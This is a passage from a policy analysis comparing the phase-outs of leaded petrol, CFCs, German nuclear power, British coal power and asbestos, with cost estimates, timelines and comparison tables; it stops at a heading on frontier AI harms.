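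The villagers were a poor comparison group too. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples. He measured lead in old ice and ancient remains, and estimated in 1965 that the natural level of lead in blood would be around 0.2 micrograms. Kehoe's villagers had up to 15, and people in British cities had 10 to 25. Because the villagers were also exposed to lead, Kehoe's comparison hid most of the effect he was looking for.

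After Patterson published this, the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled another. But he did not need the lead industry's laboratory or data, which is probably why he could see the mistake. In 1970 the federal government began funding substantial research on lead in children, for the first time since 1925.

### How engines and refineries adjusted

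By the late 1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. Collingridge used the history of the additive in a 1979 article to explain entrenchment, and returned to lead in 1984, with J. Douglas, in a study of expert advice. McEvoy's thesis gives the details of how engines and fuel came to depend on each other:

1. Lead gave refiners a cheap way to raise petrol's octane number, which measures its resistance to knock.
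2. Car makers could then build engines that compressed the fuel more. Raising the compression ratio from 7:1 to 9.5:1 made an engine about 10% more efficient, but required about ten more octane numbers.
3. European refineries normally reached 93 to 95 octane without lead, but many of these engines needed about 99, and lead was the cheapest way to make up the difference.
4. Lead also protected the seats on which the engine's valves closed. Without it, cast-iron seats wore out quickly.

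McEvoy's details also suggest that the dependence on lead was weaker than it looked. By 1979, refining technology could produce unleaded petrol good enough for all current engines, although this would take more crude oil and some refineries lacked the equipment. Protecting the valve seats required only about a third of the lead that regulations then allowed. So the main obstacle was the extra cost of fuel, which people could estimate and decide whether to pay.

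Entrenchment also affected which solutions people took seriously. McEvoy dismissed alcohol blends as impractical, citing a British working party. Needleman and Gee report that by the 1960s people had forgotten the alternatives of the 1920s, and that a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took up alcohol fuel in 1974 did not know anyone had studied it before. Today most American petrol contains about 10% ethanol, partly because ethanol raises the octane number.

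### Catalytic converters and the first rules

The United States began to remove lead from petrol largely to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and General Motors planned to achieve this with converters, in which platinum helps to break down harmful gases. Lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a reason to defend the additive.

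In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974, to protect catalytic converters, and issued a separate rule making refiners reduce the lead in all petrol in stages, to protect people's health. The agency's medical staff had pushed for the separate health rule because someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead. Ethyl and DuPont persuaded a court to overturn the health rule, but the agency won on appeal in 1976.

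The converter also made the change much easier. New cars needed unleaded petrol, while older cars could keep using leaded petrol until they wore out, so nobody had to rebuild millions of engines. Selling both fuels kept the cost down, but it meant lead would stay on the market for as long as the older cars were in use.

West Germany had moved slightly earlier, limiting lead to 0.4 grams a litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned reductions in 1971 but then delayed them, possibly because it had Europe's largest additive factory. In 1981 its government still rejected lead-free petrol. Two years later, a royal commission recommended it and ministers accepted within half an hour. By then a well-funded campaign against leaded petrol was under way and an election was close. The Germans had decided they needed catalytic converters to save their forests from air pollution, so they supported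 the British proposal for lead-free petrol across the European Community.

The industry's cost forecasts turned out to be poor. In 1973 the EPA estimated its rule would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. A full-page newspaper advertisement put the loss at a million barrels, 33 times the EPA's figure. A German study that Needleman and Gee include found that the cost to the national economy seemed insignificant and that the high estimates had come from interested parties. In 1985 the EPA put the cost of removing most of the remaining lead at about $600 million a year, and the benefits at roughly ten times that.

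### What lead did, and what removing it achieved

Lead emissions from American cars peaked in the 1970s at between 200,000 and 270,000 tonnes a year, depending on the estimate. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per 100 millilitres in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000.

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by 50% and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If nothing else had changed and blood lead were proportional to exposure, petrol would have supplied about three quarters of the lead in people's blood (37/50). The true share was probably lower, since manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and paint.

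The best-known evidence of harm came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman and his colleagues compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their test scores. Children with more lead scored about five IQ points lower (Sutton, a historian of the campaign against leaded petrol, says four). The industry called this difference small, but a five-point drop across a whole population would roughly double the share scoring below 70, from 2.3% to 4.8%, and cut the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%, given that IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15.

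A correlation like this could partly reflect poverty, since poorer families often live near busy roads. Later studies made the case much stronger. A pooled analysis of seven groups of children found a loss of about six points as blood lead rose from under 1 microgram to 10, and a considerably smaller further loss between 10 and 20. Much of the damage therefore happened at levels that American health officials had considered safe. Their threshold for concern was 60 micrograms in the 1960s, and they had reduced it to 10 by the early 1990s.

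Researchers have valued the IQ gains from lower blood lead in the United States at between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's births. This estimate depends heavily on how much a point of IQ adds to earnings, and it includes the effect of removing lead from products other than petrol. But it is hundreds of times the EPA's estimate of the yearly cost of removing lead from petrol, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if the estimate were much too high.

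Poorer countries generally took longer to phase out leaded petrol, but some rich ones were slow too. Wilson and Horrocks report that New Zealand took more than two decades, even though its own researchers had found evidence of harm to children. Innospec, the last major maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges that included bribing Iraqi officials to keep buying it. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

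The removal of lead from petrol came too late for people who had already breathed it. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. Lead that settled in soil will remain there for centuries. Some replacements for lead also did damage. Refiners in some countries kept octane numbers up by using more benzene, which causes cancer, and related compounds. In the United States, a substitute called MTBE polluted groundwater.

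### Ignorance or lack of power

In 1925 doctors knew that lead builds up in the body and that traffic would spread it, but not that doses too small to cause visible illness would lower children's intelligence. The long-term studies that the committee requested could have reduced their ignorance about how serious the harm would be and what form it would take.

The Surgeon General opened the 1925 conference by saying that no federal law let his service control the sale of a substance like leaded petrol, even if it proved harmful. The service also relied on the industry to pay for research, which helped to keep everyone ignorant of the harm. This does not fit Collingridge's sequence, because the federal government lacked legal power from the beginning, even though changing the fuel would then have been cheap.

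The officials of 1925 had one reasonable defence. An Ohio health official, who was privately a consultant to Ethyl, wrote that progress would stop if the country banned everything as suspect as lead. That would be a serious objection to a general rule against suspected products, but it is a weaker objection to delaying a single additive when another fuel would do the same job. In the 1930s, an alcohol blend called Agrol sold at the same price as leaded petrol and cost dealers about a penny more to handle.

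Money probably mattered more than evidence in the later debate as well. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him that its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the company would not spend $100 million looking for a safer additive. This is only one man's memory, but it fits how the company behaved.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Nobody had similar suspicions about CFCs, which replaced poisonous refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia. CFCs were also very stable, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics.

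In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions then follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

After the chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, a second reaction frees it to destroy another, and it can repeat this cycle up to about 100,000 times. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so losing ozone would harm even people who had never used a spray can.

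CFCs also break down slowly. CFC-12, then a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years in the air on average. If production stopped, about 61% (e^−0.5) of the CFC-12 already there would remain fifty years later. Every year of delay would therefore affect the ozone layer for generations, however quickly factories could change.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Governments started with spray cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use and were the easiest products to change. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheap propellants such as butane. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community did less, limiting its production capacity and cutting its use of CFCs in sprays by 30%. CFC use in refrigerators, foams and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production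 was rising again.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, a drop that no model had predicted.

Green (2001), in *Key Lessons from the History of Science and Technology*, uses the term "signal event" for a disaster that shocks people into reform, such as the sinking of the *Titanic*, which led to new rules on lifeboats. The ozone hole seems to have had a similar effect, but leaded petrol produced no such event for the general public. Its harm was spread across millions of children, none of whom had a visible illness that anyone could trace to petrol.

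In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and the strongest evidence came from research flights over Antarctica that month. The negotiators acted on a well-supported suspicion, whereas in 1925 Kehoe had persuaded officials not to do so with leaded petrol.

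The Montreal Protocol's design made it easy to correct. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can then tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the end of 1995. The protocol also restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country could not easily profit by staying out and supplying everyone else.

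### Producers, substitutes and the fund

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer, a promise very like Kehoe's fifty years before. In March 1988, soon after an international panel organised by NASA reported falling ozone levels, the company announced that it would stop. An important difference from leaded petrol was that scientists at public agencies and universities had collected the evidence, so the industry did not control it.

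DuPont also expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. It had largely suspended its search for them around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Chemists already knew of suitable compounds, but these cost more and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal, so limits on CFCs created a market for them. DuPont saw little future in a substitute for lead, so it had more reason to defend lead than CFCs.

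Many users of CFCs did not need a similar chemical to replace them. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder them in ways that required no cleaning. In the early 1990s, an East German refrigerator maker worked with the environmental group Greenpeace to produce a model that used ordinary hydrocarbons.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that others had caused. The treaty gave them an extra ten years or more to comply, and a fund created in 1990 with contributions from richer countries pays the additional cost of switching to substitutes. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment and would have spent $1 million anyway, the fund can cover the other $2 million. China and India joined the treaty after the fund was created. The fund has received more than $4 billion, and developing countries ended nearly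 all CFC production by 2010.

A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide between 1987 and 2060, or about $3 billion a year. It put the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion. Such a long forecast is uncertain, but the comparison is cautious because it leaves out all health effects, including those on skin cancer and cataracts.

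### The damage that remains

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that, without controls, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe could quadruple by 2100. Under the strengthened treaty, they expected rates to peak at almost 10% above normal around 2060. So even fairly prompt removal leaves some harm from the gases already released.

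The ban on CFCs also had to be policed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities took action. If scientists had stopped measuring the atmosphere once the ban appeared to have worked, the illegal production could have continued for much longer.

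The first substitutes, HCFCs, also damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do, and governments agreed in 1992 to phase them out too. The next group, HFCs, don't damage ozone but do warm the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of the most common one traps about 1,400 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. This was still an improvement on CFC-12, which traps over 10,000 times as much. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the protocol and agreed to reduce them by more than 80% over the following decades. They could correct the mistake fairly quickly because they already had a treaty, a fund and a monitoring system.

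### The two removals compared

The dates below are for the United States unless the table says otherwise.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sold | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First lasting national rule | 1973 | 1978 |
| End of ordinary sales or production | End of 1995 | End of 1995 |
| End worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from warning to rule | 51 | 4 |
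| Years from rule to national removal | 22 | 17 |
| Years from rule to worldwide removal | 48 | 32 |
| Estimated cost | About $600 million a year for the US cuts of the mid-1980s | $235 billion worldwide, 1987–2060 |
| What made it possible | Catalytic converters, independent research, two fuels sold side by side | Few producers, available substitutes, an adjustable treaty, a fund |

The United States took around twenty years to remove leaded petrol after first regulating it, and about as long to remove CFCs, which supports Collingridge's claim that late control is slow. The two cases give less support to his claim that it is expensive, because the costs, though substantial, were well below the estimated benefits, and neither removal required people to give up their cars or refrigerators.

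The first interval, from credible warning to first rule, differs far more, and it depends on which warning and which rule are counted. If Patterson's 1965 warning about lead counts as the first credible one, the gap before the first American rule shrinks from 51 years to 8. The gap for CFCs grows from 4 years to 13 if the Montreal Protocol counts as the first rule. Starting in 1965 is defensible for harm from lead at low doses, but it leaves out the decades in which the industry controlled the research that could have revealed that harm.

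Governments acted much sooner on CFCs than on leaded petrol, even though lead was a known poison and CFCs caused harm in an entirely new way. This also complicates Parson's expectation, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, that newly discovered mechanisms of harm cause more difficulty and delay than familiar ones. Parson could reply that the effect of small doses of lead on children's brains was a new discovery too. But the comparison still suggests that independent research and the producers' interests can matter as much as how familiar the harm is.

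Lead and CFCs were relatively easy to control at a late stage because they were ingredients. Once a suitable replacement existed, most of the equipment that used them could stay or wear out at its normal pace. By contrast, a country that gives up its nuclear or coal-fired power stations has to replace the equipment itself.

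## Removing power plants and building materials: nuclear, coal and asbestos

Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in April 2023, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. Asbestos is harder to remove than either, because builders put it into houses, schools and hospitals that people want to keep.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germans had argued fiercely about nuclear power since the mid-1970s, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. In June 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to end nuclear power, and parliament wrote the agreement into law in 2002. The law banned new commercial reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer some of an old reactor's quota to a newer one, so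 they had some say in which reactors closed first.

In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years. About three months after this took effect, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and Merkel suspended the extension within days. By the summer, parliament had ended the operating rights of eight of the seventeen reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, with the last to close at the end of 2022. Fukushima was a "signal event" in Green's sense, although the German reactors had not changed and do not face tsunamis. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

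These reversals made the exit more expensive. In 2016, Germany's constitutional court largely upheld the exit but ruled that the state owed the owners for some of their losses, including investments they had made because of the 2010 extension and quotas from the original deal that they could no longer use. The government settled with four companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. If it had kept to the 2002 law, it would probably have owed them little or nothing.

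### What the replacement power cost

The replacement electricity seems to have cost much more than the compensation. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

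In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. They estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), and about 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The total depends heavily on the value assigned to each life, because deaths made up just over 70% of the $12 billion, or about $7.6 million per death. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* explains that electricity prices also rose, so most producers made larger profits at their customers' expense.

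By a rough calculation, a nuclear accident would have to do many times the damage officially estimated for Fukushima to outweigh these costs. The world's reactors have had two very large accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a 0.1% chance of one each year, so avoiding that risk would be worth €3 billion a year only if an accident would do €3 trillion of damage. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. Someone who shares Collingridge's view of ignorance could reply that past accidents are a poor guide to ones nobody has imagined, such as those a war might cause.

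People also disagree about what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors. Between 2010 and 2023, yearly nuclear output fell by about 135 terawatt-hours and coal output fell by about as much, while renewable output rose by about 165. Defenders of the nuclear exit say that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. Critics reply that if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar power could have replaced nearly all the remaining coal power.

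The critics are right if renewables would have grown just as fast without the exit. Nobody can observe that, but the coalition that negotiated the exit also introduced generous subsidies for renewables in 2000, and the prospect of leaving nuclear power helped win support for them. The figures from Jarvis and colleagues are best read as the cost of closing reactors before coal plants, given the renewables that Germany actually built.

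Germany removed a technology that had supplied over a fifth of its electricity, although experts still dispute whether this did more good than harm. Late control is therefore possible, but a society can make a political decision to remove an entrenched technology before the scientific dispute is settled, and it may remove the wrong one. A closure can also be hard to reverse. Owners have begun dismantling the German reactors, and keeping some of them in working order would have cost money but preserved the option of restarting them.

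### Britain's coal exit

The world's first coal-fired power station opened in London in 1882. According to Lempriere, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, British power stations went on to burn 4.6 billion tonnes of coal and emit 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Coal's share of the country's electricity fell unevenly:

| Year | Coal's share of electricity |
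| --- | --- |
| 1990 | 70–80% |
| 2000 | About a third |
| 2012 | 39% |
| 2015 | 22% |
| 2016 | 9% |
| 2019 | 2% |
| October 2024 | 0% |

The higher figure for 1990 comes from RenewEconomy's *Last coal power station in UK shuts down*, and the figures for 2012 and 2019 from Electrek's *The UK officially closes its last remaining coal power plant*.

The first big fall in coal power came in the 1990s, when newly privatised electricity companies built gas-fired stations because they were cheap and quick to build. Concern about the climate had little to do with it. The coal industry was also losing its political strength. It had employed nearly 200,000 people before the miners' strike of 1984–85 and employed fewer than 10,000 by 2012. When the government later turned against coal power, few miners were left to oppose it, and mining towns had already suffered much of the social harm of leaving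 coal for reasons unrelated to that policy.

Two rules drove the second fall. European limits on air pollution forced owners to fit cleaning equipment or close their plants by the end of 2015. From April 2013, Britain also taxed the carbon in power station fuel, on top of the price of European emission permits. The tax reached £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015. A coal-fired station emits about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a modern gas-fired one about 0.36, so the tax added roughly £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £6.50 to that of gas power. With wholesale electricity at around £40 per megawatt-hour, a difference of nearly £10 was often enough to make gas cheaper.

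The economist Marion Leroutier estimated in 2022 that the tax cut the power sector's emissions by 20–26% in an average year between 2013 and 2017. She compared Britain with a weighted mix of other European countries that had similar emissions before the tax. The method is sensible but can't fully separate the tax's effect from that of other British policies in the same years.

When the UK gave up coal power, existing gas stations filled the gap almost at once, and wind farms then took over from them. In 2016 coal output fell by about 45 terawatt-hours and gas output rose by about 43. E3G's *Last UK coal power station closes*, a press release from a climate think tank, denies that gas replaced coal and credits wind, solar and lower demand. That is fair if one compares 2012 with 2023, since gas output was about the same in both years. But without the spare gas stations, the UK would have had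 to wait for the wind farms before giving up coal.

The government set a closing date late in the history of British coal power. In 2015 the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, announced that all polluting coal-fired stations would close by 2025, and in 2021 the government moved the date to October 2024, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *From pioneer of coal-fired electricity to harnessing the power of the wind*. By 2021 coal supplied only about 2% of electricity. The date probably did more to discourage owners from repairing old stations than to close working ones. The last station had 170 employees left when it shut, and many would stay for two years to decommission it, ABC News' *Britain's last coal-fired electricity plant is closing* reported.

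Most British coal stations dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so closing them wasted little useful life. The government paid their owners no compensation. Germany's last three reactors had started up in 1988 and 1989, and similar reactors in other countries have permission to run for 60 years. Germany has promised about €4.35 billion to the companies that mine and burn lignite, a soft brown coal, for closing by 2038 at the latest.

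Coal also shows how much a harm's visibility affects the speed of the response. In December 1952, a thick smog killed thousands of Londoners, and Parliament passed a Clean Air Act four years later, in 1956. In 1965, scientists advising the American president warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate in harmful ways, but Britain's power stations faced no binding limit on carbon dioxide until the European trading scheme began forty years later, in 2005.

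### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral whose fibres resist heat, which made it useful for insulation, brakes and cement, but the fibres also damage the lungs. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the "sharp glass-like jagged nature" of the dust and the injuries it caused. Officials ignored her and other early witnesses, as Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in his room when he started. The patient said the others had died at around thirty, and nobody checked his account. A French inspector reported about fifty deaths in the same year, and by 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

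British officials finally examined 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that 66% of those with twenty or more years in the industry had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, while none of those with less than four years had it. Rules on dust followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of manufacturing and did not protect the people who installed asbestos. The authorities brought two prosecutions under the rules in 37 years.

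Evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1955, Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, and the company's directors tried to stop him from publishing. Five years later, researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and almost always fatal cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some only as children playing on waste dumps.

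This evidence did not settle the matter because of what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". The diseases take ten to forty years to appear. Suppose a factory has dusty air in 1930 and halves the dust in 1940. By 1960, researchers can show that the air of 1930 was deadly, but managers can reply that conditions have improved. Showing that the air of 1940 was also dangerous takes another decade, and by then the managers have improved conditions again and can give the same reply. Managers can postpone action indefinitely this way, even though each reply is reasonable on its own.

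Looking only at survivors also misled people about the danger of asbestos, because those it had killed were missing from view. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers told him about healthy pensioners who still came to the annual party.

Substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s. The substitutes spread slowly because asbestos was cheap and its producers' cartels worked against them. A 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos factory, led the British government to tighten its rules. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

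Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The earlier ban would also have saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

### The American ban

The EPA started work on a ban in 1979 and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. Judge Smith's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) gave the agency's estimate that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if the benefits were discounted over time. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life saved.

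The court criticised the agency for not showing that milder measures would fail. It also objected that the agency had counted lives saved over only thirteen years and treated later benefits as an unquantified bonus. Because asbestos stays in buildings for generations and causes cancer decades after exposure, a thirteen-year limit leaves out much of the benefit.

For decades, the agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same part of the law, and many people blamed the law's requirement for cost-benefit analysis. Rothschild (2023) disagrees. In *Unreasonable Risk*, she uses archival documents to argue that the EPA could have justified the ban if it had quantified the benefits with information it already had. She also blames a long dispute with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos. If she is right, asbestos stayed on the American market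 partly because of a mistake in an official analysis, which is easier to fix than entrenchment.

Congress changed the law in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type still used in the country. By then few uses remained. Eight plants still made chlorine with asbestos filters, while two thirds of American chlorine came from plants that used none, according to the EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024). The agency stopped asbestos imports for chlorine plants immediately but gave the eight plants five to twelve years to convert, so that water companies would not run short of disinfectant.

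Industry groups challenged the ban as too strict, while a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. Bursick and Hansen (2025), in *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, reported that the EPA told the court in June 2025 it meant to reconsider parts of the rule. The EPA dropped the idea a month later. On 19 November 2026, the court that had struck down the first ban dismissed all the challenges to the second. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, wrote that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The court did not consider whether the ban was lawful.

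The ban therefore stands as the agency wrote it (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*), but no court has approved the agency's reasoning. Similar rules remain vulnerable. In September 2026, other judges of the same court struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). Time probably favours the asbestos ban, though, because companies that have paid to convert their plants have less reason to want the old rules back. The industry groups had already dropped one of their arguments in May because the companies were complying with the requirement it challenged (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit*).

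### Asbestos in the walls

A ban on sales does not remove what people have already installed. The British government's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) still put asbestos deaths at around 5,000 a year. Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. The number may only now be starting to fall, 25 years after the ban, because most of those who died breathed in the fibres before 1980.

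Asbestos remains in about 300,000 British non-domestic buildings and many more homes, according to a 2022 parliamentary committee report, *The Health and Safety Executive’s approach to asbestos management*. The committee wanted the government to clear it from public and commercial buildings within forty years. Ministers refused to set a deadline, arguing that removal would disturb the material and expose more people. The committee's chair, Stephen Timms, replied in a statement published by the trade association UKATA that exposure would probably rise anyway as builders opened up old walls to insulate them.

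Undamaged asbestos releases few fibres and careless removal releases many, but if asbestos is left in place, later repairs to the building could disturb it. In March 2025 Timms, by then a minister in the department responsible, told Parliament that the government was committed to "working towards asbestos removal" from workplaces, and that officials were still trying to find out how much was there and in what condition (Timms, 2025, *Buildings*).

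### Five removals compared

The table adds leaded petrol and CFCs to the three cases above. Germany had regulated reactor safety from the start, so the first rule listed for nuclear power is the first one meant to end its use. The warning listed for coal is the one about climate change.

| | Leaded petrol (US) | CFCs (US) | Nuclear power (Germany) | Coal power (Britain) | Asbestos (Britain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
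| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 | No agreed date | 1965 | 1898 |
| First lasting rule | 1973 | 1978 | 2002 | 2005 | 1931 |
| End of ordinary sale or use | 1995 | 1995 | 2023 | 2024 | 1999 |
| Years from warning to rule | 51 | 4 | – | 40 | 33 |
| Years from rule to removal | 22 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 68 |
| Estimated cost | $600 million a year in the mid-1980s, about a tenth of the benefits | $235 billion worldwide, about half the benefits | €3–8 billion a year | No agreed total | No agreed total; delay cost the Dutch 41 billion guilders |
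| Substitutes | Other ways to raise octane | Other chemicals and methods | Coal and imports, then renewables | Gas, then wind and solar | Mineral wool, glass fibre and others |
| Producers or owners | A few additive makers | A few chemical firms | Four utilities | About ten companies | A few producers, countless users |
| Life of the equipment | 10–20 years | 10–20 years | 40–60 years | 40–50 years | As long as the building |
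| Compensation | None | A fund for poorer countries | €2.4 billion to owners | None for closing | Payments to victims |
| Visibility of the harm | Low | High after the ozone hole | High after Fukushima | High for smog, low for climate | Low for decades |

In four of the cases, removal took about twenty years from the first lasting rule. These durations depend partly on which rule starts the count. The 68 years for asbestos become 30 if the count starts with the stronger British rules of 1969, and the 19 years for coal become 11 if it starts with the carbon tax of 2013.

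A substitute existed in every case, sometimes for decades before anyone used it widely, so a substitute alone is not enough to remove a technology. Gas stations replaced coal quickly in Britain because they were already built and the carbon tax made them cheaper to run than coal stations. The age of the equipment also seems to matter a great deal. Mostly by accident, Britain waited to close its coal stations until they were nearly worn out.

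A technology with few producers can be easier or harder to remove. Germany could negotiate its nuclear exit with only four utilities, but asbestos producers were also few enough to form a cartel. The number of places where people use a technology may better predict how hard it is to remove. The EPA could plan individually for eight chlorine plants to stop using asbestos, but no government could do that for 300,000 buildings containing it.

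Until recently, researchers studied how technologies spread much more than how they disappear. Some now use the word "exnovation" for deliberately ending a technology's use. *Technologies in Decline* (2023), a collection edited by Zahar Koretsky and colleagues, treats decline as a process that needs its own explanation and policies. A 2022 review by Gregory Trencher and colleagues traced the growing use of phase-outs to cut carbon emissions. British coal illustrates why a separate policy may be necessary. Wind farms can add to a country's electricity supply without closing any coal stations, and in Britain a tax and pollution limits pushed the old stations out.

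Researchers have measured compensation the most carefully. Lola Nacke and colleagues found in 2024 that more than half of the countries that had pledged to phase out coal power were compensating those who would lose from it, with more than $200 billion in total. Most of the money went to governments and companies, and only a small share went directly to workers. Countries with more ambitious plans paid more, perhaps because compensation makes such plans politically possible, or perhaps because closing more plants earlier creates more losses to compensate. Nacke and colleagues calculated that similar payments for China and India could exceed all current international climate finance.

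Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. There are about as many possible explanations as cases, and several of the conditions occur together. For example, owners of old equipment also tend to ask for less compensation.

### What a list of removals leaves out

A list of successful phase-outs has the same fault as the asbestos pensioners' party, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose governments try to remove twenty harmful technologies. They remove five after about twenty years each, and the other fifteen are still in use after sixty. Someone who studies only the five will conclude that removal takes about twenty years, even though most of the technologies were still in use after sixty.

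Some attempts to remove these same technologies have failed. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and parliament set 2010 as the final date, but Sweden still has six working reactors and now plans more. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors by 2025 and repealed it in May 2025. Like Germany, both countries had a deadline, substitutes and few owners. The world still burns about as much coal as it ever has and mines more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

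Countries that succeed in phasing out coal are also unusual. Jessica Jewell and colleagues found in 2019 that the members of an international alliance to phase out coal power were mostly rich, used relatively little coal and had older power stations. China's coal stations average only about fifteen years old, so China would lose far more years of use by closing them than Britain did by closing its own.

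Even after a technology is completely removed, most of its harm may remain. Much of the carbon dioxide from British coal will stay in the air for centuries. Germany has no permanent site for its most radioactive waste and does not expect to choose one before the 2040s. In 2017 its utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund for storing the waste, ten times what the government later paid them for closing their reactors early.

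## What is known about the harms of frontier AI

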